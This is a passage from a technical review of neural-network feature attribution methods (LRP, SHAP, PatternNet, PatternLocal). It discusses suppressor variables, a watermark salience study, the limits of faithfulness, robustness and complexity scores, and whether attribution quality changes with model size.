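$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))} = \frac{1}{1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry is the covariance between one feature and the output, divided by the output's variance. A suppressor's entry is zero because the model has removed the disturbance from its output, so the suppressor and the output no longer vary together.

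Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that the direction of the filter depends mostly on the disturbance. If the second instrument were less sensitive and recorded $d/10$, the model would need a weight of −10 on it. Anyone who read the weights as importance would conclude that the suppressor matters ten times as much as the feature that contains the signal. LRP-0 and interventional SHAP would still give (4, −3) because they multiply the larger weight by the smaller input. The pattern would also remain (1, 0).

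### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks by treating every neuron as a small linear model with its own filter and pattern. They also used it to explain the noise in basic LRP maps. For a linear model, LRP-0 multiplies the filter by the whole input, which contains both signal and disturbance. In the example, the map splits into two parts:

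$$(4, -3) = \underbrace{(1, 0)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{(3, -3)}_{\text{disturbance}}.$$

The two disturbance terms cancel when the model adds them up to make its prediction. An attribution map shows each term separately, so it is noisy even though the model filters out the disturbance completely. This adds to the explanation by Kim and colleagues, who traced noisy maps to background that networks fail to filter out.

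PatternNet and PatternAttribution estimate each neuron's pattern from training data, using the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output. PatternNet then runs the usual backward pass for gradients with patterns in place of weights, as *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes. The result shows what the detected signal looks like in the input. PatternAttribution instead uses the product of weights and patterns, which shows how much each part of the signal contributes to the output. In the example, this product is (1 × 1, −1 × 0), so the map is (1, 0).

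Choosing a suitable baseline has the same effect. The input (3, 3) has the same disturbance as (4, 3) but no signal. With (3, 3) as the baseline, SHAP also gives (1, 0). For a photograph, this would require an image with the same lighting and background but without the object, which users rarely have.

Kindermans and colleagues examined every neuron in VGG-16 to check whether real networks contain structured noise. Directions learned from the data captured more information about a neuron's output than its weights did. This suggests that part of many neurons' weights serves to cancel such noise.

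However, each pattern in PatternNet and PatternAttribution describes a neuron's output, not the label, so these methods don't guarantee that a suppressor gets zero attribution in a deep network. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) notes that both methods have shown weaknesses on nonlinear tests with suppressors.

### Why larger, noisier datasets contain more suppressors

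A feature is useful as a suppressor only if its noise correlates with the noise in an informative feature. In the model that Wilming and colleagues studied, $x_1$ contains the signal plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and $x_2$ contains only noise with standard deviation $\sigma_2$. If the two noises have correlation $c$, the best classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

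With no correlation, the suppressor gets no weight. With equal standard deviations and $c = 0.5$, its weight is half that of $x_1$, and the model removes 25% of the noise variance. With $c = 0.9$, its weight is nine tenths that of $x_1$, and the model removes 81%. Stronger correlation therefore increases both the model's accuracy and the suppressor's attribution.

More features also give the model more ways to cancel noise. Suppose $k$ instruments replace the second one, and each records $d$ plus an independent error with variance 1. A model that keeps a weight of 1 on $x_1$ removes the most noise by giving each of the other features a weight of $-1/(k+1)$. The results below are for an input with $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, where all $k$ errors happen to be zero.

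| Suppressors | Noise variance left in the output | LRP-0 attribution of each suppressor | Suppressors' share of absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 43% |

Interventional SHAP gives the same attributions. With 100 suppressors the model is nearly perfect, but only one of the 101 features in its attribution map has any link to the target. The map describes the model correctly, although it is too detailed as a description of the data.

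Images are especially likely to have this problem because neighbouring pixels share lighting, shadows and blur. Gjølbye and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on artificial images of simple shapes in noise. They kept the signal strength fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with spatially smoothed noise. As they did, the attribution maps from every existing method they tested matched the shapes less well.

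### Whether these attributions are false positives

Wilming and colleagues would count the −3 in the example as a false positive. They consider a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the target, and $x_2$ has none.

*Explainable AI needs formalization*, by some of the same researchers, argues that most practical uses of attribution maps depend on this requirement. A doctor who sees that a model relies on an apparently irrelevant feature may reject a good model. A biologist may spend months on a gene that has nothing to do with the disease. Someone who uses the map to choose a treatment may change a suppressor, which can change the prediction without helping the patient. If sex gets a large attribution in a hiring model, the model may be discriminating, or it may be using sex to remove a bias from another feature.

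One could argue that −3 describes the model correctly, because the output rises from 1 to 4 if the second instrument fails and reads 0. *Explainable AI needs formalization* accepts that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses. Faithfulness tests also support this argument, since removing $x_2$ raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 1. Wilming and colleagues regard this as a flaw in those tests.

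Janzing and colleagues' distinction between a real property and the number entered into the algorithm explains much of the disagreement. If we change only the recorded value of $x_2$, the output changes, but if we change the disturbance itself, both instruments respond and the output stays the same. *Explainable AI needs formalization* uses a similar example to question whether a model "uses" a feature when its output is independent of that feature.

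It therefore seems fair to call the attribution a false positive when a reader takes the map as evidence about the disease or the loan applicants, but not when the reader only wants to know how the model calculates its output. Unfortunately, people often use one map for both purposes.

The definition can also miss features that predict the label only in combination. Suppose two independent signals are each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the label depends only on whether their signs match. Neither signal alone is associated with the label, so a test of one feature at a time would count both as unimportant, just like a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues recognise that their definition covers single features and leave more complex cases to future work.

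*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, so it recommends simulations with realistic data for each application.

### The watermark study

One of the best-known successes of LRP involved a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the watermark in LRP maps and found that it was much more common in one class. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in all classes.

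They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained convolutional networks under three conditions:

- In the confounded condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- In the balanced condition, it appeared on half of each.
- In the third condition, no training image had a watermark.

The networks in the confounded condition learned to use the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured how often a network correctly ranked a random pair of images, one from each class. For these networks, the rate was 0.92 on confounded test images but fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common in both classes. The networks from the balanced condition had a rate of about 0.89 on every test set.

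The researchers then explained the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution of pixels in the watermark area by the average for the whole image. In all three conditions, this ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it.

The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained, expressed as $R^2$.

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Training condition, all three | Training condition, confounded or balanced |
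|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The ratio was almost the same whether or not the watermark predicted the class during training. The training condition mattered more when the comparison included networks trained without watermarks, but attributions to the watermark were highest in those networks. High attribution on a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to rely on it.

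These results apply to only some versions of SHAP and LRP. The SHAP method was GradientSHAP with an all-zero baseline, which is a black image under the usual colour coding. LRP-αβ used α = 2 and β = 1. The study didn't include KernelSHAP, conditional SHAP, LRP-z+ or LRP-γ. It used default settings for every method and only one type of network, which had three convolutional layers.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect *salience*, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image. They also retrained the networks with the colour coding reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same, but GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area received without the watermark. LRP-αβ and Deconvolution still mostly gave it more.

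This reversal probably occurs because GradientSHAP and LRP-ε both multiply gradients by pixel values here, at least approximately. Bright pixels have large values under the normal coding and small ones under the reversed coding, so the multiplication makes the watermark's attributions larger relative to those of darker pixels in the first case and smaller in the second. For these two methods, part of the salience effect comes from the arbitrary choice of which colour to code as zero.

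A second experiment gave similar results. Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with or without linking lightness to the class. Every method except deconvolution, four of the five, gave the lightness channel more attribution in brighter images and less in darker ones, regardless of training.

The maps may still reflect the model's behavior. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.87 when half the images had one, so the watermark did affect their outputs. A network from the balanced condition may also use the watermark as a suppressor, detecting it in order to subtract its effect. High attribution to the watermark would be correct in both cases. Comparing the attributions with the change in output after removing the watermark would show how much of the attribution reflects a real effect on the model.

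The ratio also ignored the signs of the attributions. We would expect the watermark to push the output consistently towards "dog" in the confounded condition, while positive and negative attributions might largely cancel in the balanced condition. The ratio can't distinguish these cases, though it does correspond to what people see when they look for bright areas in a heatmap. Testing the networks on balanced data revealed the shortcut much more clearly than the ratio did.

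### Methods that correct for suppressors

PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies patterns to individual predictions of nonlinear models. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs around the input. KernelSHAP can do this, as can LIME, a related method that weights altered copies of the input by their similarity to the original.
2. Apply this linear model to real training examples, with more weight on those close to the input.
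3. Calculate the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output, and divide it by the output's variance plus a small constant that keeps the estimate stable.

The researchers' example has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and one disturbance, $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the model calculates $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$. At $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so it gives $x_3$, a suppressor that contains only the disturbance, as much weight as $x_1$. PatternLocal gives attributions in the proportions (1, 2, 0).

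That result assumes the features have the same covariances near the input as in the whole dataset, which is true only if the neighbourhood is large. In the two-instrument example, weighting training examples by a normal curve with standard deviation 10 gives (0.99, −0.01), but a standard deviation of 1 gives (0.67, −0.33). A very local explanation therefore removes less of the suppressor's contribution.

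On artificial images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes. It also did well when the shapes moved and rotated, but simple edge detectors matched or beat it when that task had correlated noise.

The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a proportion of the largest possible distance, and what share of the attribution fell outside the lesions. Lower values are better on both measures.

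| Method | All regions: distance | All regions: share outside | Strongest regions: distance | Strongest regions: share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |

PatternLocal did worse than GradientSHAP on both measures when all attributions were included. When only attributions above 0.9 (out of a maximum of 1) were included, PatternLocal had the smallest distance of any method, but much more of its attribution still fell outside the lesions than GradientSHAP's, although GradientSHAP's share outside varied greatly between images. The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods is therefore too strong.

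The researchers also tuned the adjustable methods, including PatternLocal, on validation images with known shapes or lesions. Users usually can't do this in practice because they don't have such images. PatternLocal also needs enough similar training examples, with corresponding parts in roughly the same place. This is a reasonable requirement for brain scans but not for most photographs.

PatternGAM, another 2025 method, applies the same idea to additive models. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that PatternGAM and PatternLocal both improved results on nonlinear benchmarks and that, under well-defined conditions, they give attribution only to features associated with the target.

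Patterns can introduce the opposite error by giving credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose we add a third instrument that records $s$ exactly, but the model remains $x_1 - x_2$. The filter is (1, −1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 0, 1), since the third reading varies with the output. An auditor who reads the pattern would conclude that the model uses the third instrument. Multiplying filter and pattern, as PatternAttribution does, gives (1, 0, 0), which leaves out the unused third instrument but also the second, the suppressor. The model still depends on the second instrument, and if that instrument failed, the prediction would change from 1 to 4.

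## What scores of sparsity and faithfulness can and cannot show

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real network in advance, so researchers often compare maps using automatic scores computed from only the map and the model. The usual scores measure faithfulness to the model, robustness to small changes in the input, and complexity (how widely the attribution spreads over the features), but a bad map can score well on any of them.

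### How the scores work

A deletion score masks features in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and tracks the model's output. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, define it as

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input with its $k$ highest-ranked features masked. A low value is good because it means that the output fell quickly. Some researchers report the average drop instead, so for them a high value is good.

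Faithfulness correlation also uses the size of the attributions. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, draw random sets $S$ with a fixed number of features, replace each set with baseline values $b_S$, and calculate

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(b_S, x_{\bar S})\Bigr).$$

Some researchers measure complexity as the entropy of the attribution shares, so the simplest map has all the attribution on one feature. Others use the Gini coefficient or count the attributions above a threshold. None of these scores uses the model.

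Robustness scores compare a map with the maps of nearby inputs. The *max sensitivity* of Bhatt and colleagues is the largest distance $D$ between the map at $x$ and the map at any data point within radius $r$ that has the same output:

$$\max_{\|z - x\| \le r,\; f(z) = f(x)} D\bigl(\phi(x), \phi(z)\bigr).$$

A small example shows how these scores can mislead. The model $f = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ outputs 10 when every feature is 1. With a zero baseline, SHAP and LRP-0 both give the correct attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares these attributions with three wrong maps that also sum to 10. The correlation is computed by replacing one feature at a time, and the deletion score breaks ties at random.

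| Map | Attributions | Entropy (bits) | Deletion (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.85 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Too sparse | 9.7, 0.2, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.23 | 2.5 | 0.78 |
| Too even | 2.65, 2.55, 2.45, 2.35 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Wrong feature | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 4.5 | −0.77 |

The map that puts all the attribution on the least important feature has the best possible complexity score. The first three maps have equal deletion scores because they rank the features in the same order. The map that is too even still has a perfect correlation, since adding the same constant to every attribution does not change the correlation when all the sets are the same size.

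A method that returned any one of these maps for every input would also get the best possible max sensitivity, 0. But a correct map can score badly on robustness. In the zigzag function with slopes of 11 and −9, a point on a rise and a point on the next fall can have the same output and be only about 0.001 apart. LRP-0 correctly reflects the slope at both points, but its attributions differ by about 20.

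### Equal deletion scores for different maps

The same thing happens with real data. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, explain a whole model instead of one prediction. They define the value of a set of features as the variance of the predictions when only those features vary and the rest stay at a baseline. They divide the total variance among the features using the *nucleolus*, a rule from cooperative game theory. A group of features has a shortfall if it could produce more variance alone than its members receive in total. The nucleolus makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

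One model is a linear regression that predicts the prices of 807 mobile phones. The other uses boosted decision trees with 15 features to forecast the size of retail orders. The deletion score here is the average change in the prediction, so a higher score is better.

| Model | Method | Deletion score | Gini coefficient | Features that carry 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone prices | Nucleolus | 0.980 | 0.616 | 3 |
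| Phone prices | SHAP, average size | 0.980 | 0.556 | 3 |
| Phone prices | LIME, average size | 0.980 | 0.531 | 3 |
| Retail orders | Nucleolus | 0.412 | 0.587 | 6 |
| Retail orders | Shapley value of the variance | 0.380 | 0.581 | 6 |
| Retail orders | TreeSHAP, average size | 0.390 | 0.257 | 10 |

Deleting features in random order scored 0.666 for phone prices and 0.325 for retail orders.

For phone prices, all three methods ranked the features identically, so their deletion scores had to be equal. But the main camera's share was 6.7% under the nucleolus, 12.6% under SHAP and 14.8% under LIME. Delbianco and Tohmé note that deletion can't detect such differences. Relevance Rank Accuracy, which counts how many top-ranked pixels fall inside a marked region, also depends only on the ranking.

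For retail orders, the scores don't show that TreeSHAP's attributions are too detailed. The nucleolus is sparser than TreeSHAP and has a higher deletion score, but the Shapley value of the variance is almost as sparse as the nucleolus and has the lowest deletion score of the three.

Part of the difference in concentration probably comes from the units. If two independent features typically move the output by 2 and 1, their shares of the average absolute effect are 67% and 33%. Their shares of the variance are 80% and 20% because variance squares the effects, so the attribution looks sparser even though the model is the same. The retail model had no skill on new orders (its $R^2$ was −0.033), so these attributions describe how the model varies its forecasts and are not reliable evidence of why people order more.

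### A reliability index and its limits

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn robustness into an index. They make a change that should hardly matter, such as adding slight noise to the input, duplicating a feature, training the model a little longer or moving one step along a time series. They measure the average distance $\Delta$ between the maps before and after, and define the Explanation Reliability Index as

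$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}.$$

With slight input noise, DeepSHAP had distances of 0.76 to 0.98 on brain recordings, activity sensors and electricity demand, which correspond to an ERI of 0.51 to 0.57. In a separate test, a map that never changed had a perfect ERI of 1 over time, but a predictive model using features chosen with that map had an $R^2$ of about 0. Gradient × input had an ERI of only 0.21 over time, yet the features chosen with it gave an $R^2$ of 0.87.

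Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Even "necessary" seems too strong, as the zigzag shows.

The test with duplicated features also penalizes splitting credit between copies, which is one of the disputed ways to treat them. It drops the copy's attribution and compares the remaining attributions with the explanation after merging the two features. Suppose conditional SHAP gives a feature and its copy 0.25 each, and gives the merged feature 0.5. The distance is then 0.25 and the ERI is 0.8, although SHAP only divided the same credit between two copies of one measurement.

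The ERI can also depend on the units of the attributions. With an ordinary distance, dividing every attribution by 100 reduces a distance $\Delta$ of 0.95 to 0.0095 and raises the ERI from 0.51 to 0.99. Some of the published numbers also need checking, such as a SHAP distance of −0.29, which is impossible and would give an ERI of 1.41. MCIR, the method with the best results, has a distance of zero by construction. The experiments did not include LRP.

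### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Another weakness of deletion is that a photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data. That alone may make the network's output fall, even if the masked pixels didn't matter. Gevaert and colleagues limit this effect by masking at most 15% of the pixels.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). It masks the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every image, trains the network again on the masked images, and measures its accuracy. Low accuracy is supposed to mean that the method found the important pixels.

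ROAR retrains the network on masked images so that it is used to them, but the maps explain the original network. Suppose a model uses $x_1$ and ignores an exact copy, $x_2$, so a map correctly attributes the output to $x_1$ alone. When ROAR removes $x_1$, the retrained model learns to use $x_2$ and accuracy stays the same, so the correct map appears useless. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it measures how informative features are in the data. They add that the retrained network may learn from the shape of the masked area.

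In ROAR, several popular methods did no better than random deletion, which surprised many researchers and conflicted with theory. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2026) traces this conflict to information that remains after the deletion, especially in features with negative attributions.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and cars, and fur in a cat picture raises the cat score by 1 and the dog score by 2. If the two scores were equal before and we ignore cars, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.50 to 0.27. Fur therefore gets a negative attribution for "cat", even though it raised the cat score.

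ROAR deletes the features with the highest attributions first, so it removes fur from dog pictures, where fur has a positive attribution, but leaves it in cat pictures. Fur then appears mainly in cat pictures, and the retrained network can use it to recognise cats. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, this deletion makes shared features such as fur more informative about the class.

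One proposed test keeps the highest-ranked features instead of deleting them, so high accuracy after retraining is evidence that the ranking is good. The fastest version retrains only the network's final layer, which leaves most of the original model unchanged and is about 100 times faster than retraining the whole network.

Cai and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of small photographs. With 90% of the pixels deleted, all three methods scored worse than random deletion on ROAR. When the researchers kept the top-ranked pixels instead, Integrated Gradients came first on every dataset, followed by SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, as they had expected from theory.

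This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they judge the test by the expected order, which the test is supposed to check. The argument about fur doesn't depend on that order and is more convincing. Keeping features can also fail to reveal an omission. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, a map that omits one of them still passes.

### LRP in the LATEC benchmark

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that compares 17 explanation methods using 11 faithfulness scores, 6 robustness scores and 3 complexity scores. It covers images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds. For each type of data, it uses three datasets, two convolutional networks and one transformer. It tests 7,560 combinations in total, each on 50 inputs.

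On images, LRP ranked first of the 17 methods on all three complexity scores, but between 11th and 16th on ten of the eleven faithfulness scores. It ranked first on the remaining faithfulness score, which measures whether inputs with similar maps get the same predicted class. Klein and colleagues warn that this score works poorly on ImageNet, where a small sample contains few images of any one class.

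They attribute the pattern to LRP's tendency to mark very few features. The resulting map looks simple, but it omits features that matter, which lowers faithfulness. The small set of marked features can also change quickly, which lowers robustness. The image results, when separated by type of network, partly contradict this explanation.

| Overall rank on images (1 is best) | LRP | GradientSHAP | KernelSHAP |
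|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, convolutional (14 methods) | 11.5 | 1 | 13 |
| Faithfulness, transformer (17 methods) | 16.5 | 1 | 15 |
| Robustness, convolutional | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Robustness, transformer | 14 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Complexity, convolutional | 3.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Complexity, transformer | 2 | 15.5 | 17 |

LRP's poor robustness on images came mainly from the transformer. On convolutional networks, it tied with two other methods as the most robust, so its sparse maps were not unstable there.

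The LRP rules were different too. For convolutional networks, Klein and colleagues used LRP-ε with ε = 0.0001 in the linear layers and LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 in the convolution, pooling and normalisation layers. For transformers, they used LRP-z+ in every layer, and relevance was not conserved. They did not test AttnLRP, so LATEC's transformer results don't show how LRP performs with rules designed for attention.

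LATEC's sparse LRP maps seem to conflict with reports that LRP maps are noisy, but three differences make the findings compatible:

- The noisy maps came mostly from LRP-0 and LRP-ε, whereas LATEC's γ of 0.25 is close to the value that gave Maeß and colleagues their lowest entropy on ImageNet.
- Klein and colleagues kept only positive attributions. A cancelling pair such as 51 and −50, which counts as an even spread, then becomes a single attribution with an entropy of 0.
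- Complexity scores ignore where the pixels are. A hundred bright pixels scattered over an image have the same entropy as a hundred in one compact patch, although the scattered ones look like noise.

A map can therefore look noisy and still score as sparse. Klein and colleagues found the opposite with Grad-CAM, whose smooth, blurry maps look simple but ranked among the more complex. For this reason, they advise caution with all three complexity scores.

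The proposed explanation for LRP's low faithfulness is plausible but not proven. The rankings don't show how many pixels LRP marked, or whether marking more would have raised its faithfulness. Dropping negative attributions could also have lowered it.

KernelSHAP's low ranks are even weaker evidence about Shapley values. Klein and colleagues divided each image into about 200 patches of 16 × 16 pixels but ran KernelSHAP with only 10 samples. The default for that many features is about 2,400.

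The scores also often disagreed with each other. For four methods, including gradient × input, the scores for a given criterion agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. Occlusion, which measures importance by covering patches of the image, ranked 3rd on a faithfulness score that also removes patches, but 15th and 16th on two scores that remove pixels in order of attribution. A method can therefore rank high on a score simply because the two work in similar ways.

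### Whether rankings carry over to other data

Gevaert and colleagues tested attribution methods on eight image datasets and found that the results varied significantly between datasets, even for the test that randomises a network's weights. They recommend recalculating the scores for each application. Klein and colleagues, however, concluded that rankings usually carry over between datasets of the same kind. They averaged over many scores, which could hide differences that show up in individual scores.

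Both studies suggest caution when the data are very different. In LATEC's convolutional networks, GradientSHAP ranked first for faithfulness on images but last of 11 methods on point clouds, so Klein and colleagues' claim that it consistently ranks among the best is too strong. LRP's rank improved from 11.5 of 14 on images to 5 of 11 on point clouds.

Changing the network can affect a method's score as much as changing the data. Cai and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between keeping and deleting the highest-ranked pixels on ImageNet, where a larger gap is better. The gap for Integrated Gradients was 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on the transformer Swin-T, while the gap for GradientSHAP fell less, from 20.7 to 15.6. A published ranking can reasonably guide the choice of which methods to try, but those methods still need to be tested on the model in question.

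### Testing whether a sparse map omits features

Suppose a map gives a few features all the credit. To find out whether the others really don't matter to the model, a user can combine several tests:

1. Calculate the map again with more samples, different random seeds and automatic feature selection turned off. For LRP, merge the normalisation layers and keep the negative attributions. Any zeros that disappear came from the software or its settings.
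2. Keep only the marked features and replace the rest. If the output changes substantially, the map omits something.
3. Replace only the marked features. If the output barely changes, other features can take their place.
4. Leave the marked features alone and replace random groups of the others. If the output changes, the map omits features whose effects cancel when they are all present.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other replacement values, such as blurred pixels or values from similar inputs. A result that appears only with black pixels may come from unfamiliar images.

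No single step is enough. The four models below all output 1 when every feature is 1 and 0 when every feature is 0, and each model's map assigns all the attribution to $x_1$.

| Model | Output with only $x_1$ | Output without $x_1$ | Output without $x_2$ | Is the map correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
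| $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

Removing $x_1$ gives the same result for the first two models, so a deletion score can't distinguish them. Keeping only $x_1$ reveals the AND but not the OR. The last model passes both tests and fails only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are separated.

Testing every pair among thousands of unmarked pixels would take too long, but random groups work well for a cancelling pair like this one. A group made of a random half of the unmarked pixels contains exactly one pixel of the pair about half the time, so ten such groups would miss the pair with a probability of about 0.1%.

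## Experiments that vary the network

Gradients become more erratic as networks with random weights get deeper, so larger trained networks might also have noisier maps. Testing this requires trained networks of several sizes and a score that is comparable across them.

### Eleven image classifiers

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compares four ResNets, three DenseNets and two vision transformers, plus pretrained versions of one ResNet and one DenseNet. The networks range from 6.9 million parameters (DenseNet-121) to 302.8 million (the transformer ViT-L/16).

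The networks classified photographs of pets, chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19, and chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). All three datasets include masks that show the location of the animal or the diseased area. The researchers trained each network three times with different random seeds and explained its predictions for 200 test images per run.

They used five methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation, which shuffles 16 × 16 patches between images and measures the effect on the model. They didn't test LRP. GradientSHAP was the only SHAP method, and its ranking score, described below, was within 0.004 of the score for Integrated Gradients on every network. The results therefore provide little evidence about exact Shapley values or KernelSHAP.

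### Relevance Rank Accuracy and Dual-Polarity Precision

*Relevance Rank Accuracy* takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the mask contains and counts how many of them are inside it. If $G$ is the set of pixels in the mask and $P$ is the set of the $|G|$ pixels with the highest attributions, the score is

$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

On average, a map of random numbers scores the fraction of the image that the mask covers. This chance level is 0.297 for pets, 0.181 for COVID-19 and 0.014 for collapsed lungs.

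Cedro and Chlebus also introduced *Dual-Polarity Precision*, which rewards positive attribution inside the mask and negative attribution outside it. If $q^+$ is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the mask and $q^-$ is the share of the negative attribution that falls inside, the score is

$$\mathrm{DPP} = \frac{q^+ + (1 - q^-)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q^+ - q^-}{2}.$$

A random map with both signs scores 0.5 whatever the size of the mask, and so does any map whose positive and negative attributions are spread in the same way. If 90% of each falls on the animal, the score is still 0.5, even though the attributions are concentrated in the right place. This is a serious weakness of the score for noisy gradient maps, in which neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs.

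For methods that give only positive attributions, such as Grad-CAM, the paper states a baseline of 0 and a maximum of 0.5. The baseline should be higher, because a random positive map scores half the fraction of the image that the mask covers. This score is about 0.15 for pets, 0.09 for COVID-19 and 0.007 for collapsed lungs. The two transformers' Grad-CAM scores of 0.155 and 0.158 on pets are therefore close to chance.

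### GradientSHAP results by size

The table gives the Relevance Rank Accuracy of the GradientSHAP maps. The transformers started from pretrained weights, while the other networks shown here were trained from scratch.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pets | COVID-19 | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | – | 0.297 | 0.181 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.345 | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 0.346 | 0.233 | 0.027 |
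| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.336 | 0.216 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.349 | 0.226 | 0.021 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.354 | 0.209 | 0.030 |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 0.354 | 0.223 | 0.031 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.355 | 0.206 | 0.028 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 0.348 | 0.213 | 0.024 |
| ViT-L/16 | 302.8 | 0.325 | 0.214 | 0.021 |

All the networks scored slightly above chance, and the scores didn't rise or fall consistently with size. Tests within each family found a significant difference in three of nine cases, and the largest network didn't have the highest score in any of them. Dual-Polarity Precision was between 0.495 and 0.503 for every network and dataset, so the shares of positive and negative attribution inside the mask differed by at most one percentage point on average.

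Across the five methods and both scores, 42 of 90 tests showed a significant difference between network sizes. The largest network had the highest score in 11 of the 90. Most effects were negligible or small, but Grad-CAM on COVID-19 improved clearly as the DenseNet grew, from 0.221 to 0.285 to 0.323.

The choice of method affected the scores more than the choice of network. On pets, GradientSHAP scored between 0.325 and 0.356 across all 11 networks. For the pretrained ResNet-50, the five methods scored between 0.356 and 0.458.

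The significance tests probably make the differences between sizes look more certain than they are. They treat the 600 maps for each architecture as independent, but those maps come from only three trained networks. GradientSHAP scores typically varied by about 0.01 between training runs, which is as large as many of the differences in the table.

### What changed along with size

Depth and parameter count rose together within each family, so this study can't separate their effects. Across families, DenseNet-201 is the deepest network but has fewer parameters than ResNet-34. Its layers are also connected differently, though, so any difference between the two networks could come from the architecture.

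The seven networks trained from scratch used the same optimiser, initial learning rate and limit of 100 epochs. Training stopped early when a network no longer improved, so the number of epochs could differ. Accuracy was nearly equal on two of the datasets, where the networks trained from scratch had an AUC of at least 0.98. AUC is the share of random pairs of images, one from each class, that a network ranks correctly. On collapsed lungs, ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.86 or 0.87 for the others trained from scratch, so it may have localised poorly because it was a poorer classifier.

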